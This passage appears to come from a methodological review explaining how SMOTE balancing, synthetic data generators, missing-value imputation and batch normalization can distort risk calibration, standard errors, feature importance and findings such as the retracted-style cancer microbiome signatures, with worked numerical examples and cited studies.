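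Synthetic patients could raise residence and work in the ranking when a table stores these categories as numbers. If 0 stands for a rural home and 1 for an urban one, SMOTE can create a patient with a value of 0.37. No real person has that value, and SMOTE adds patients only to the stroke class, so a decision tree can learn that anything between 0 and 1 means stroke. Rounding to whole numbers removes this clue, but Gholampour does not say whether the program rounded the values.

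Some evidence favours balancing. Stańdo and colleagues describe an experiment by Patil and colleagues on one highly imbalanced data set, in which SMOTE preserved the correlations between features. Patil and colleagues considered it acceptable to explain the balanced model on this condition. The result is expected, because SMOTE uses the same t for every variable in a row. Covariances therefore shrink by the same factor as variances, which leaves correlations unchanged, so checking correlations cannot detect the reduced variance.

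In *An Experimental Study on the Rashomon Effect of Balancing Methods*, Cavus and Biecek (2024) also looked at sets of models that were about equally accurate. After balancing, the models in a set disagreed more often about individual cases, but their disagreement about the order of the features did not change significantly. The second result is weak evidence because the published formula takes the highest rank correlation between the reference model and any other model in the set, so it measures only how closely the most similar model matches the reference.

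The argument that SHAP works better with balanced data comes mostly from studies of stability. *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data* (Rai, He and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which balanced data often gave more stable explanations. Rai and colleagues predicted lung cancer from British general-practice records, with 8,412 cases among about 1.4 million people. They trained models on equal-sized datasets, with the share of cancer patients ranging from 50% down to the original 0.6%, and compared the ten most important features for the same 100 test patients. These features changed with the class balance. The researchers used the balanced model as the reference because most published studies balance their data, so the comparison does not show which ranking is closer to the truth.

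Their balanced set also contained no synthetic patients. They made it by discarding the records of healthy people, and because all the sets were the same size, it had fifty times as many real cancer patients as the set in which 1% had cancer. More real cases would make an explanation more stable whatever the balance. SMOTE adds no real cases, so these results don't support using it to improve SHAP explanations.

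SHAP measures a prediction against background data, and the choice of that data separately affects the result, as in the example of fever and cough. Someone who wants to know how a patient differs from a group in which half are ill can build a balanced background from real patients.

### Predicted risks

A risk model is calibrated if its predictions match what happens, so that about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% turn out to have the disease. AUC does not measure calibration, because doubling every predicted risk leaves the order of the patients, and therefore the AUC, unchanged.

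Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested the effect of balancing malignant and benign cases, using data from 3,369 premenopausal women with an ovarian or nearby tumour, about 20% of which were malignant. They fitted logistic regressions to predict malignancy from age, tumour diameter and the number of small projections inside the tumour. They balanced only the training data, by SMOTE, by copying malignant cases or by discarding benign ones. The AUC on real test patients was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without balancing, but balancing made the predicted risks far too high, when they had been about right on average without it.

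The size of the error follows from the class sizes. The training data had 518 malignant and 2,177 benign tumours, so balancing the classes multiplies the odds of malignancy by 2,177/518, or 4.2. A woman whose true risk is 20% then gets a prediction of about 51%. On the log-odds scale the expected shift is 1.44, and van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured errors between 1.32 and 1.50. In their simulations where 1% of patients had the disease, the expected shift was 4.6 and the median error was at least 4.5.

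These errors can harm patients. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues calculated the benefit of referring women to a cancer surgeon when their predicted risk exceeds a threshold, subtracting the harm of unnecessary referrals. At thresholds of 30% or more, following the balanced models was worse than referring nobody.

The unbalanced model found only about 30% of the malignant tumours when it classed tumours with a predicted risk above 50% as malignant. Lowering the threshold to 19%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, raised this to about the level that balancing achieved, between 69% and 75%, with a similar number of false alarms. The unbalanced model ranked the women by risk as well as the balanced models did, but a threshold of 50% was a poor choice when only about one tumour in five was malignant.

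Researchers can also correct the average risk afterwards by subtracting the shift. In the simulations, this brought the average error close to zero for nearly all the models. Subtracting the shift does not correct the spread of the predictions, which was too wide after SMOTE. The narrower rare class probably contributes, because a model trained on a class that varies less than the real one will make predictions that are too extreme.

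Later studies extended the result to other models. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations by Carriero and colleagues with several machine-learning methods. In these simulations, models trained without balancing were calibrated as well as the balanced models or better, and recalibration did not fully correct the balanced ones. Andersen and colleagues then tested balancing on ten real clinical data sets with 605,842 patients, on subjects from diabetes to deaths in intensive care. They invited the developers of several published models to retrain them with only the class balance changed, and they balanced only the training data.

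SMOTE lowered the AUC by a median of 0.01, and random copying lowered it by 0.002. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), worsened, rising by a median of 0.029 to 0.080 depending on the method. The AUC clearly improved in only one case, from 0.88 to 0.91 for low blood sugar in intensive care. That gain came from discarding common cases, and the Brier score rose from 0.016 to 0.118.

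One result suggests that flexible models can learn to recognise synthetic patients. Andersen and colleagues used XGBoost to predict undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of their participants had. Balancing the data should shift the log odds by about 3.2. The measured error was 3.3 after random copying but only 1.8 after SMOTE. This would happen if the model had learned to tell synthetic patients from real ones, because it would then give high risks to the synthetic patients and lower risks to real people. SMOTE did more harm to AutoGluon, a tool that combines several models. Its AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.73, and its predicted differences in log odds between patients were about six times too large. The predictors included categories such as sex and ethnicity, which SMOTE can turn into impossible fractions. Andersen and colleagues name such unrealistic combinations as a possible cause of harm, but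 did not test whether the models were using them.

In one data set from *Interpretable machine learning for chronic kidney disease prediction*, 11.4% of the patients had the disease, so predicting 11.4% for every patient gives a Brier score of about 0.10. A logistic regression scored 0.076 without SMOTE and 0.130 with it, so SMOTE made its risk estimates worse than giving everyone the same number. Oversampling before splitting the data can hide this damage, because the test set is then balanced as well. *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, a study of features computed from medical images, found that this error made the Brier score look better.

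Some researchers still see a use for balancing. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, a study of deaths after heart surgery, cites work by Yang and colleagues in which a mixture of oversampling methods improved the detection of rare deaths and the model's performance at other hospitals. It also cites Welvaars and colleagues, who found that balancing could raise the apparent AUC of some machine-learning models but often produced risk estimates that were too high, and a review that found mixed effects. Andersen and colleagues tested balancing only to equal class sizes and did not examine recalibration in depth. A researcher who finds a real gain in AUC could therefore keep the balanced model and recalibrate it on real patients, though most of the data sets above showed no such gain.

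### Why synthetic records are not new evidence

A generator trained on data from 100 patients can produce a million synthetic records, but all of them derive from those 100 patients. If the 100 were older on average than the population they came from, the synthetic patients will be too, however many there are.

The resulting error is easy to calculate for an average. Suppose a generator learns the distribution of age from n real patients, adding no error beyond that of the sample, and produces m synthetic ones. If σ is the standard deviation of age, chance variation in the real sample contributes a variance of σ²/n to the synthetic average, and the draws from the generator add σ²/m. The usual formula for the standard error, σ/√m, includes only the second part. The correct value is σ√(1/m + 1/n), which is larger by a factor of √(1 + m/n).

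With n = 100 real patients and m = 1,000 synthetic ones, the standard errors are too small by a factor of √11, or about 3.3. A test at the 5% level is meant to reject the null hypothesis when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from the null value. Here it rejects at 0.59 true standard errors, which happens about 55% of the time when the null hypothesis is true. Adding the 100 real patients to the table raises this rate to 57%. With 10,000 synthetic patients alone, the rate is about 85%, because generating more records shrinks the calculated standard errors but doesn't reduce the chance error in the original sample.

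In *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, Decruyenaere and colleagues (2023) measured how often tests on synthetic patients give false positives, using several kinds of generator. They simulated patients with an age, a disease stage, a biomarker, a therapy and a survival outcome, in samples of 50 to 5,000, and repeated each simulation 200 times. They trained the generators on each sample, produced as many synthetic patients as there were real ones, and tested whether the average age equalled its true value. With the usual standard error, the false-positive rate was above 5%. Raab and colleagues (2016) had proposed multiplying the standard error by √(1 + m/n), where m is the number of synthetic patients and n the number of real ones. This correction lowered the rate to about 5% for statistical generators, which fit explicit probability models, but the rate stayed too high for deep-learning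 generators.

They then repeated the exercise with census data, treating 45,222 people as the whole population and drawing samples of 5,000. A 95% confidence interval should contain the population's true value in about 95% of samples. The table shows how often the intervals did so for real records and for synthetic records from Synthpop, a statistical program, and CTGAN, a generative adversarial network for tabular data.

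| Quantity | Source of the records | Usual standard error | Corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | Real | 95.5% | not needed |
| Average age | Synthpop | 83.5% | 95.0% |
| Average age | CTGAN | 12.2% | 13.2% |
| Effect of age on income | Real | 98.0% | not needed |
| Effect of age on income | Synthpop | 70.5% | 87.0% |
| Effect of age on income | CTGAN | 59.4% | 77.2% |

The 83.5% figure agrees with the formula, which predicts 83.4% when m = n. The correction works there because Synthpop resamples the real ages. It works less well for the effect of age on income, because Synthpop generated income with a more flexible method that adds its own errors.

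For CTGAN, the correction barely helps with the average age. Decruyenaere and colleagues explain that such networks avoid overfitting by sacrificing some accuracy in individual quantities for a good overall fit. The resulting error shrinks more slowly than the 1/√n rate the formula assumes, so the problem grows with sample size. In the simulations, the usual standard error for CTGAN's average age was 46% too small with 50 patients and 79% too small with 5,000.

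The network could also lose real effects. In the simulated data, older patients were more likely to die, but the effect of age estimated from CTGAN's records was about 98% too small. An analyst using those records would have missed a true risk factor.

Decruyenaere and colleagues found the same problems in generators designed to protect privacy, and recommend a statistical generator with explicit formulas if the records will be used to test hypotheses. Someone who receives only the synthetic table needs to know the number of real records (n) as well as the number of synthetic ones (m), because they cannot make the correction without n.

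Synthetic records can add information if the generator learned from other patients, but the evidence then comes from those patients. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) proposes a way to use synthetic records that limits false positives even if the records are wrong. The researcher sets a level α for the test, such as 5%, and an extra tolerance ε, such as 2%, and the method guarantees a false-positive rate below α + ε. In the paper's simulations, when the synthetic data were good, the method had the same false-positive rate as a test on the real data alone and detected true effects more often.

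## Missing values filled in: gene expression and patient records

Imputation puts estimates in the same table as real values, where an analyst can easily treat them all as measurements. Suppose 100 patients have a first measurement, but only a random 50 of them have a second. Both measurements have a standard deviation of 1, and they correlate at 0.30 among the 50 patients who have both. The analyst fits a regression line to those 50 and fills each gap with the line's prediction, which is 0.3 times the patient's first measurement (with both values expressed as differences from their averages).

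The correlation in the completed table is about 0.41. As with the slope in the first section, the predictions have too little scatter. Their variance is only 0.3² = 0.09, against 1 for the 50 measured values, so the variance of the whole column is 0.545. The covariance is still 0.30, so the correlation is 0.30/√0.545 ≈ 0.41. In general, if a share m of the values is missing, a correlation of ρ becomes ρ/√(1 − m(1 − ρ²)). With nine tenths of the values missing, 0.30 would become 0.71.

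The result also looks more certain. A correlation of 0.30 in 50 patients has a p-value of about 0.03. A correlation of 0.41 in 100 patients has a p-value of about 0.00003, although the analyst has collected no new data.

Multiple imputation avoids both errors:

1. Draw a regression line at random from the range that is plausible given the 50 complete patients.
2. Fill each gap with the prediction from that line plus a random error. The errors have the same spread as the real patients' distances from the line, which here means a variance of 0.91.
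3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 to make several completed tables, and run the analysis on each.
4. Average the results, and include the variation between tables in the standard error.

The random errors bring the variance of the predictions back up to 0.09 + 0.91 = 1, so the correlation stays at about 0.30. For step 4, analysts use the statistician Donald Rubin's formula. With M tables, the squared standard error is W + (1 + 1/M)B, where W is the average squared standard error within a table and B is the variance of the estimates between tables. Suppose five tables give slopes of 0.18, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.42. Then W is about 0.0093, B is about 0.0085, and the standard error is 0.14. A regression on the 50 complete patients alone has the same standard error, so the filled-in values do not make the evidence look stronger than it is.

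Multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE) is a common way to fill gaps in many columns of a table. It predicts the missing values in each column from the other columns in turn.

### Single cells and their zeros

When a gene is active, the cell copies it into RNA. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts these copies for thousands of genes in each of many cells, and most of the counts are usually zero. Some zeros are real, because the gene was inactive in that cell. Others are technical, and the review *Navigating single-cell RNA-sequencing* traces them to causes such as failures in converting RNA to DNA, weak amplification and too little sequencing. If a cell contains five copies of a gene's RNA and the method has a 10% chance of catching each one, it misses all five 59% of the time and records a zero that looks the same as a real one.

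Biologists have therefore written many programs that replace doubtful zeros with estimates. (Normalization can also change zeros and create a pattern, as in the cancer study in the next section.) Geneticists have long filled gaps in people's DNA data in a similar way, but Andrews and Hemberg (2019) point out in *False signals induced by single-cell imputation* that genetic imputation takes its estimates from an outside reference, often the 1000 Genomes Project. Single-cell researchers had no such reference, so their programs calculated the estimates from the same data they were filling in.

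Filling in missing gene-expression values and then looking for genes that differ between groups of similar cells is circular. A typical program finds cells with similar profiles and makes their values more alike, which sharpens the differences between groups. Suppose a gene has no connection with cell type, but its average happens to be 0.1 standard deviations higher in 200 cells of one type than in 200 of another, a typical chance gap for groups of that size. A t-test gives t = 1 and a p-value of about 0.32. If the program replaces each value with the average of 20 similar cells of the same type, the gap stays about the same, but the spread within each type falls by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. The same test now gives t = 4.5 and a p-value of about 0.00001.

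Andrews and Hemberg tested six programs. MAGIC and knn-smooth average over similar cells, and dca is a neural network that compresses and reconstructs each cell's profile. SAVER, scImpute and DrImpute use a statistical model to estimate which low values are doubtful. For the first test, they simulated 1,000 cells of two types with 500 genes. Half the genes were ten times as active in one type as in the other, and the other half varied independently. They added no technical zeros beyond ordinary sampling noise, so a program that repairs such zeros should have left the table almost unchanged.

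All six programs made it easier to detect the real correlations among weakly active genes. But MAGIC and dca also produced false correlations above 0.75 between independent genes, at all levels of activity. DrImpute created false correlations mostly among weakly active genes, and knn-smooth and scImpute created a few among moderately active ones. Only SAVER strengthened the real correlations without adding false ones. SAVER had an advantage in this test because it assumes that counts follow a negative binomial distribution, which Andrews and Hemberg had used to generate the data.

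For a harder test, they used real mouse cells from the Tabula Muris collection. In each data set they took the two most similar cell types and picked the genes that showed no sign of differing between them (p-value above 0.2). They shuffled these genes' values across the cells of both types, which removed any real difference that remained. Then they filled in the missing values and tested the shuffled genes again, with a correction strict enough that fewer than one gene per data set should have passed.

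MAGIC, dca and knn-smooth made between 20% and 80% of the shuffled genes appear to differ. With SAVER and DrImpute, the share was close to zero in some data sets and more than 90% in others, so a good result in a simulation did not guarantee a good one on real cells.

A shuffled gene can come to differ between two cell types because the unshuffled genes still separate the types, and a program that averages similar cells will mostly average within a type. Andrews and Hemberg also suspect an error in correcting for library size, the total number of RNA copies counted in a cell, because every program except DrImpute tended to shift all the shuffled genes in one direction. DrImpute shifted genes in random directions, as it would if it amplified noise. Two programs could also produce opposite differences for the same gene. After MAGIC, the shuffled gene *Zfp606* appeared more active in one type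 of pancreas cell than in another, and after knn-smooth it appeared less active.

Andrews and Hemberg also checked whether findings held up across two sequencing technologies, 10X Chromium and Smart-seq2, using six tissues that the Tabula Muris researchers had sequenced with both. They looked for marker genes, which are more active in one cell type than in the others. Without imputation, 95% of the genes that were significant markers in both data sets marked the same cell type. After imputation, the figure fell to between 70% and 80% when they accepted weak markers. It returned to 95% when they kept only genes that separated a cell type from the rest with an AUC of at least 0.9, which left more markers than the raw data had. Imputation was therefore least reliable for weak effects, where researchers most want its help. Researchers who want to detect more genes can instead relax the significance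 threshold on the raw data, which in the simulations gave similar sensitivity with fewer false positives.

### Benchmarks that favour some programs

*A systematic evaluation of single-cell RNA-sequencing imputation methods* (Hou, Ji and colleagues, 2020) compared 18 programs. The researchers first measured how closely each filled-in cell resembled a bulk sample, which contains RNA pooled from many cells of the same kind. Sixteen programs improved the match. But a program can do well on this measure by making cells more alike. In one cell line, the average of all the unfilled cells matched the bulk sample better than individual filled-in cells did.

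Later steps of the analysis benefited less. Most programs did not improve the grouping of cells into types or the ordering of cells along a path of development. Thirteen of 16 programs brought the single-cell results closer to the bulk results for genes with large differences between cell lines, but only two did so for genes with small differences. Structure also appeared in simulated cells that originally had none, and it followed library size.

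Hou and colleagues split cells of a single type into two random groups and found fewer false differences than Andrews and Hemberg. With most programs, few or no genes appeared to differ. The random split probably explains much of the gap, because no gene separates the groups and a program is therefore no more likely to average within one group than across both. Andrews and Hemberg tested the situation researchers face when they compare real cell types.

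Hou and colleagues rank MAGIC, kNN-smoothing and SAVER highest overall, although the first two produced many false differences in the shuffling test. MAGIC did well at matching bulk samples and grouping cells, but worse at ranking genes by statistical evidence. Hou and colleagues found that it made the spread within groups much too small, which led to p-values that were too small. Andrews and Hemberg also accept that imputation may be useful for visualizing data, because it exaggerates existing structure.

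More recently, Huang, Chow and colleagues (2025) defended imputation in *An in‐depth benchmark framework for evaluating single cell RNA‐seq dropout imputation methods*. They began with 21 programs, kept the ten that were generally no worse than leaving the data alone, and tested those on a wide range of tasks. They recommend ALRA and their own program, afMF, both of which rebuild the table from a small number of underlying patterns. In one check, with healthy people as the control, ALRA and afMF raised the share of monocytes (a type of white blood cell) that had an active antiviral response only in Covid-19 patients, whereas the other programs also raised it in healthy people.

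Even with the recommended programs, software that infers which cells are signalling to each other reported abnormally many interactions after imputation, and Huang and colleagues believe these were false. Imputation also didn't help when they added up the cells of each sample before comparing samples. They wrote afMF themselves, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence for it.

Programs can avoid part of the circularity by using information from outside the table. *Evaluating the Utilities of Foundation Models in Single‐Cell Data Analysis* describes how large networks trained on other cells can fill gaps, either directly or after further training on a reference data set. *Spatial information matters* compares programs on measurements taken at known positions in a slice of tissue. For one widely used technology, most programs struggled to produce data that grouped the positions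 better than the unfilled data did. gimVI and Tangram, which draw on a separate single-cell data set, were among the better ones. But a reference can only supply what it contains, so if it has no diseased cells, a program may fill gaps in a diseased cell with healthy values, and the analyst will then underestimate what the disease changes.

### Tests that no doctor ordered

Gaps in hospital records often have a reason. Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing values. Digitale, Franzon and colleagues illustrate them with hospital examples in *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*. A value is missing completely at random if, for example, a technician forgets to record it. It is missing at random, a confusing name, if the chance of a gap depends only on things in the record, as when nurses measure height less often in patients of a certain weight. It is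 missing not at random if the chance depends on something unrecorded, often the value itself. For example, lactate, a blood value that rises when tissues lack oxygen, may be missing because the doctor expected it to be normal.

A filled-in value can therefore reveal the doctor's judgement. Suppose doctors measure lactate in the 400 of 1,000 intensive-care patients who look most ill, and 100 of the 400 die. Of the 600 untested patients, 12 die. Among the tested patients, the lactate value is unrelated to survival. The measured values average 3.0, which is above the normal range, and an analyst fills every gap with 3.0. A decision tree can isolate that value with two cuts, as in the blood-test example in the first section. It then gives the untested patients a 2% risk of death and the tested ones a 25% risk.

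The average risk is 11.2%, so if lactate is the model's only input, SHAP attributes to it a 9.2-point reduction in risk for each untested patient and a 13.8-point increase for each tested one. The tree has picked up the doctors' decision to order the test, but lactate looks like a strong predictor, and a plot of its effect would suggest that a lactate of exactly 3.0 protects against death.

The hospital already knows who has had the test when it makes the prediction, so this is not data leakage. The model's AUC is a fair estimate for new patients at the same hospital, as long as its doctors keep ordering tests the same way. If the hospital begins to test everyone, the pattern disappears and the model's predictions get worse.

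Digitale and colleagues have some evidence that models exploit such constants. They used records of 886 children on breathing machines, in which the white blood cell count was missing from 77% of the four-hour periods and the pulse from less than 1%. They filled all the gaps to make a complete table, deleted values from it in various ways to make 300 incomplete tables, and compared methods of filling the new gaps. Filling with the column's average gave the least accurate values. Yet decision trees trained on these values to predict whether a child could soon breathe without the machine had almost the best balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of correct answers in the two classes). A linear model, which cannot isolate a single value, did not do as well with them. Digitale and colleagues suggest that the trees may have used the pattern that the constant creates, but they did not test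 this directly.

Carrying the last measured value forward gave the best predictions overall. This method had an advantage because Digitale and colleagues had made their complete table partly by copying neighbouring readings, but it was still among the most accurate on values present in the original records.

An analyst can also add a column that records whether each value was missing. This makes the source of the information visible, and some researchers have found that it improves predictions. Others object that such columns depend on local habits and may fail at another hospital. Digitale and colleagues left them out for this reason.

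A high score is hard to interpret when the pattern of missing values carries information. *Evaluating the Cyclical Hybrid Imputation Technique (CHIT) under MCAR, MAR, and MNAR* lists three published models for the same kidney-disease data set, with accuracies between 99.8% and 100%. One of the research teams filled the gaps using data from similar patients. The scores do not show whether the models relied on the blood values or on the gaps. Testing a model trained only on which values are missing would show how well the gaps alone predict the disease.

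### Good predictions and misleading importance

A model can also classify well when the filled-in values are poor. *The impact of imputation quality on machine learning classifiers* (Shadbahr, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) combined five imputation methods with five types of classifier on three clinical data sets and two simulated ones. The share of missing values in the test data affected the AUC far more than the choice of imputation method did, and some classifiers did well even after imputation had badly distorted the data.

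The usual measure of imputation quality would not have revealed the problem. Researchers delete known values, fill them in again and calculate the average squared error. In the example at the start of this section, filling with the regression's prediction gives an average squared error of 0.91. Adding the random error doubles it to 1.82, although the correlation stays at 0.30 only when the random error is added. Similarly, MICE had the largest squared errors on Shadbahr and colleagues' intensive-care data but reproduced their distribution best.

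In the 2022 preprint *Classification of datasets with imputed missing values*, Shadbahr and colleagues tested whether poor imputation affects explanations by simulating data in which 25 features were equally important. By design, each feature's SHAP values should also have been spread symmetrically, so they treated lopsided values as a sign of distortion. For each of three classifiers, they compared two accurate models, one trained on values from MICE and one on values from a method that had reproduced the data's distribution badly. The SHAP values were less lopsided after MICE for 21 of the 25 features with a random forest, 19 with NGBoost and 15 with XGBoost.

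Fifteen of 25 is not much better than chance, and lopsided SHAP values don't necessarily mean the ranking is wrong. The experiment supports the claim that two accurate models can have different feature importances because of how someone filled in the missing values, but it doesn't show how often a researcher would pick the wrong feature.

Filling gaps with the average can make a substance with no effect look more important than the one that matters. Suppose a hormone affects a disease score, and a second substance in the blood has no effect but has a correlation of 0.8 with the hormone. Both have a standard deviation of 1. With complete data, a linear regression gives the hormone a weight of 1 and the second substance a weight of 0. If half the hormone values are missing at random and the analyst replaces them with the average, the weights become 0.53 and 0.59. The second substance gains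 weight because it provides the only information about the hormone level in patients whose value is missing. By SHAP it is more than twice as important as the hormone, because the hormone's SHAP value is zero for every patient with a filled-in value. These weights are reasonable for predicting the score, but a researcher who reads the ranking as a list of causes would study the wrong substance.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues prove in *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (2024) that, in a regression with one input, a missing value filled in with the feature's mean has a SHAP value of zero. If half the patients in the test data have such a gap, the feature's average importance therefore falls by about half.

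They also deleted between 20% and 80% of the values in a data set on Californian housing, where latitude was the most important feature in the complete data. With 20% missing, income became the most important whichever imputation method they used. The method with the best predictions did not always have the most faithful explanations. With 40% missing, MissForest, which predicts each missing value with a random forest, led to better predictions than DIMV, which uses the relationships between columns and assumes a normal distribution. The squared error was 0.239 for MissForest and 0.268 for DIMV. But the SHAP values after DIMV were closer to those from the complete data, with a squared difference of 0.067 against 0.093.

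Vo and colleagues also warn against letting XGBoost handle missing values itself, because its SHAP values were the furthest from those of the complete data. This comparison is less convincing because the reference was a linear regression, so some of the difference comes from changing the type of model. They cite a study by Payrovnaziri and colleagues in which MICE gave more stable feature rankings than filling with the average or with values from similar patients.

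These comparisons test whether an importance score is right on average. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, tested whether its stated uncertainty is right. They simulated data sets with 1,000 rows, deleted 10%, 20% or 40% of the values, and calculated 95% confidence intervals for three measures of a feature's effect, including SHAP. After a single imputation, by the average or by MissForest, the intervals in most cases contained the true value less than 95% of the time. With multiple imputation, they usually contained it close to 95% of the time.

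Part of that success was luck. Golchian and Wright explain that MICE overestimates the variance, while the resampling they used to fit several models underestimates it. The two errors often cancelled, but they may not in other data.

In another test, on 1,599 red wines, Golchian and Wright deleted 40% of the values and predicted each wine's quality score. The squared error was 0.41 with complete data, 0.42 after MICE and 0.48 after filling the gaps with the average. Filling with the average made alcohol, the most important feature, look much less important than it was. It also gave narrower confidence intervals than the complete data, which made the wrong result look more certain.

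### Using the outcome to fill the gaps

In these simulations, MissForest erred in the other direction and overstated the importance of features. Golchian and Wright suggest this may be because they included the outcome among the columns MissForest uses to predict missing values. The example at the start of this section shows why this could happen. If the first measurement is the outcome and the second is a risk factor, filling in each missing risk factor value with its prediction from the outcome raises their correlation from 0.30 to 0.41.

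Leaving the outcome out of multiple imputation also distorts results, by weakening the estimated relationship. If an analyst fills half the risk factor's values with random draws that ignore the outcome, the filled-in values are unrelated to it, so the correlation falls from 0.30 to 0.15. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) cites two opposite rules from earlier mathematical work. An analyst who uses multiple imputation to estimate a relationship must use the outcome, but one who fills each gap with a single best prediction should never use it.

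The second rule is a problem for prediction models, because no one knows a new patient's outcome yet. Tsvetanova and colleagues simulated 600 combinations of conditions to find out which ways of filling gaps work together when building, testing and using a model. If doctors will have to enter every value, the researcher should build and test the model with multiple imputation that includes the outcome. If doctors may leave gaps, the researcher should fill gaps the same way at all three stages, without using the outcome at any of them. Other combinations mostly gave a misleading estimate of how well the model would work in practice. When the chance of a gap depended on the missing value itself, as with the untested lactate, no way of filling the test data gave a correct estimate for a model that needs every value.

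Wongyikul, Jirattikanwong and colleagues reported a related problem in real records in *Comparing Imputation Methods for Clinical Prediction Model Development under Complex Missingness Scenarios* (July 2026). They took 8,245 heart patients with complete data, built models on one half after deleting values, and tested them on the other half. When 30% to 60% of the values were missing from a single variable with a simple relationship to the outcome, every method gave an AUC of about 0.75, the same as with complete data. In more complex cases, MissForest did well on the patients used to build the model but worse on the others. Multiple imputation also gave less stable predictions. Filling gaps from the most similar patients was the most consistent method.

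That result is compatible with the shuffled-gene result, where averaging over similar cells did badly, because the two studies used different tests. Wongyikul and colleagues judged the methods by their predictions for other patients, while Andrews and Hemberg judged them by whether each reported difference was real. A method can predict well and still be a poor choice for finding out which genes or blood values matter.

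## Cancer types told apart by microbes that were not there

Some gene-expression programs fill in zeros to repair failed measurements. In a well-known case from cancer research, the zeros were correct and a program replaced them anyway. The researchers were using it to remove technical differences between laboratories, not to invent records or fill gaps, but it had the same effect as faulty imputation.

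In March 2020, Gregory Poore, Rob Knight and colleagues reported in *Nature* that different kinds of tumour contain different microbes. Their data came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of DNA and RNA sequences from tumours and from the same patients' blood and healthy tissue. A sequencing machine reads the genetic material in a sample as short fragments, called reads, so if a tumour contains a bacterium or virus, some reads should come from it. Poore and colleagues took the reads that did not match the human genome, compared them with 59,974 microbial genomes, and counted the matches for 1,993 genera (groups of related species) in 17,625 samples.

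According to *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023), the original paper covered 33 cancer types and reported a distinctive microbial signature in 32. It reported mostly 95% to 100% accuracy for classifiers trained to tell one cancer type from all the others. It also described classifiers that separated tumours from healthy tissue for 15 types, or recognised one of 20 types from microbial DNA in the blood.

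The blood result suggested a new kind of cancer test. Poore and Knight, in *Diagnosing cancer by microbial signatures*, saw "a fascinating opportunity to build human cancer diagnostics" from microbial genes. Knight co-founded Micronoma to develop such tests. The company had raised $17.5 million by August 2023, according to MDedge's *The Long, Controversial Search for a ‘Cancer Microbiome’*, and US regulators had given it a designation that speeds up clinical trials.

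### A shrimp virus in the adrenal gland

Some of the microbes the classifiers relied on most would not be expected in a human body. *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure* (Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer, 2023) listed the top feature for several cancer types. For bladder cancer it was *Leucothrix*, a bacterium from seaweed, and for prostate cancer it was *Ignicoccus*, which lives in sea-floor hydrothermal vents. For cervical cancer, which is almost always caused by human papillomavirus, it was a genus of viruses that infect grapevines. For adrenocortical carcinoma, a rare cancer of the adrenal gland, it was *Hepandensovirus*, which infects shrimp and other crustaceans.

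An odd microbe name does not prove that a classifier is wrong. The program that identifies the reads might have mistaken a related microbe that was present for the one it named. Some of the top features were also plausible. One for liver cancer was the genus of the hepatitis B virus, which can cause that cancer. But the odd names led Gihawi and colleagues to examine the underlying data.

Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer also noted that only five of the 33 classifiers trained on the most strictly cleaned data were significantly more accurate than always giving the more common answer. Adrenocortical carcinoma accounted for 79 of about 18,000 samples, so always answering "no" is right 99.6% of the time. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can detect a rare cancer. However, a classifier that doesn't beat this baseline can still rank patients well by how likely they are to have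 the cancer.

### Human DNA counted as bacteria

One error inflated the microbial counts. Many human reads got through the first filter, and the microbial database did not include the human genome. The database did include thousands of unfinished bacterial genomes, some contaminated with human DNA, so human reads matched them. For one bladder tumour, Poore and colleagues had counted 327,985 reads of *Streptococcus*. Gihawi and colleagues found one read when they used a database of finished genomes, including the human genome. Among the bladder cancer counts of ten or more, 98.5% were at least ten times too high.

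Inflated counts alone do not explain how a classifier could tell 32 cancers apart. In a 2023 reanalysis on his website, *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses*, Gerry Tonkin-Hill doubted that human reads could account for all the strong signals. The other error, which Poore and colleagues made when they normalized the counts, is a better explanation.

### How the zeros came to differ

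Sequencing centres use different machines and procedures, so the same tumour can give different counts at different centres. To remove these differences, called batch effects, Poore and colleagues used Voom, a program designed for gene-expression counts, followed by supervised normalization of microarrays (SNM).

Voom converts each count to a logarithm. Zero has no logarithm, so the program first adds 0.5 to every count, then expresses the result per million reads in the sample. A microbe with no reads gets log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.05) = 3.32 in a sample of 50,000 reads and log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.1) = 2.32 in a sample of 100,000. This difference does little harm in gene-expression data, where most genes have some reads, but 60% of the entries in the microbe table were zero.

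SNM then estimates how much each technical variable, such as the sequencing centre, raises or lowers the values, and subtracts that amount. This can give different values to zeros that were the same. Suppose every zero has the value 3.0 after the logarithm, and every sample that contains a certain microbe has the value 8.0. No sample from centre A contains the microbe, and one in ten from centre B does. The average is 3.0 at centre A and 3.5 at centre B, so SNM subtracts 0.5 from every value at centre B. The zeros there are now 2.5, while those at centre A are still 3.0. A classifier can use this difference to identify which centre handled a sample, even if the sample does not contain the microbe.

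Knowing which centre handled a sample narrows down its cancer type considerably. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking the tumor microbiome* that all the data for ten cancer types, including adrenocortical carcinoma, came from the University of North Carolina. Washington University's centre handled only four types.

SNM is "supervised" because the user also names a biological variable whose effect it should preserve. Here that variable was the sample type, meaning tumour, blood or healthy tissue. SNM therefore did not receive the cancer type directly, but it did receive the label that the tumour-versus-healthy classifiers had to predict. Critics at first thought the variable was the cancer type. Poore, who also publishes as Sepich-Poore, pointed out the mistake, and Tonkin-Hill corrected his own account.

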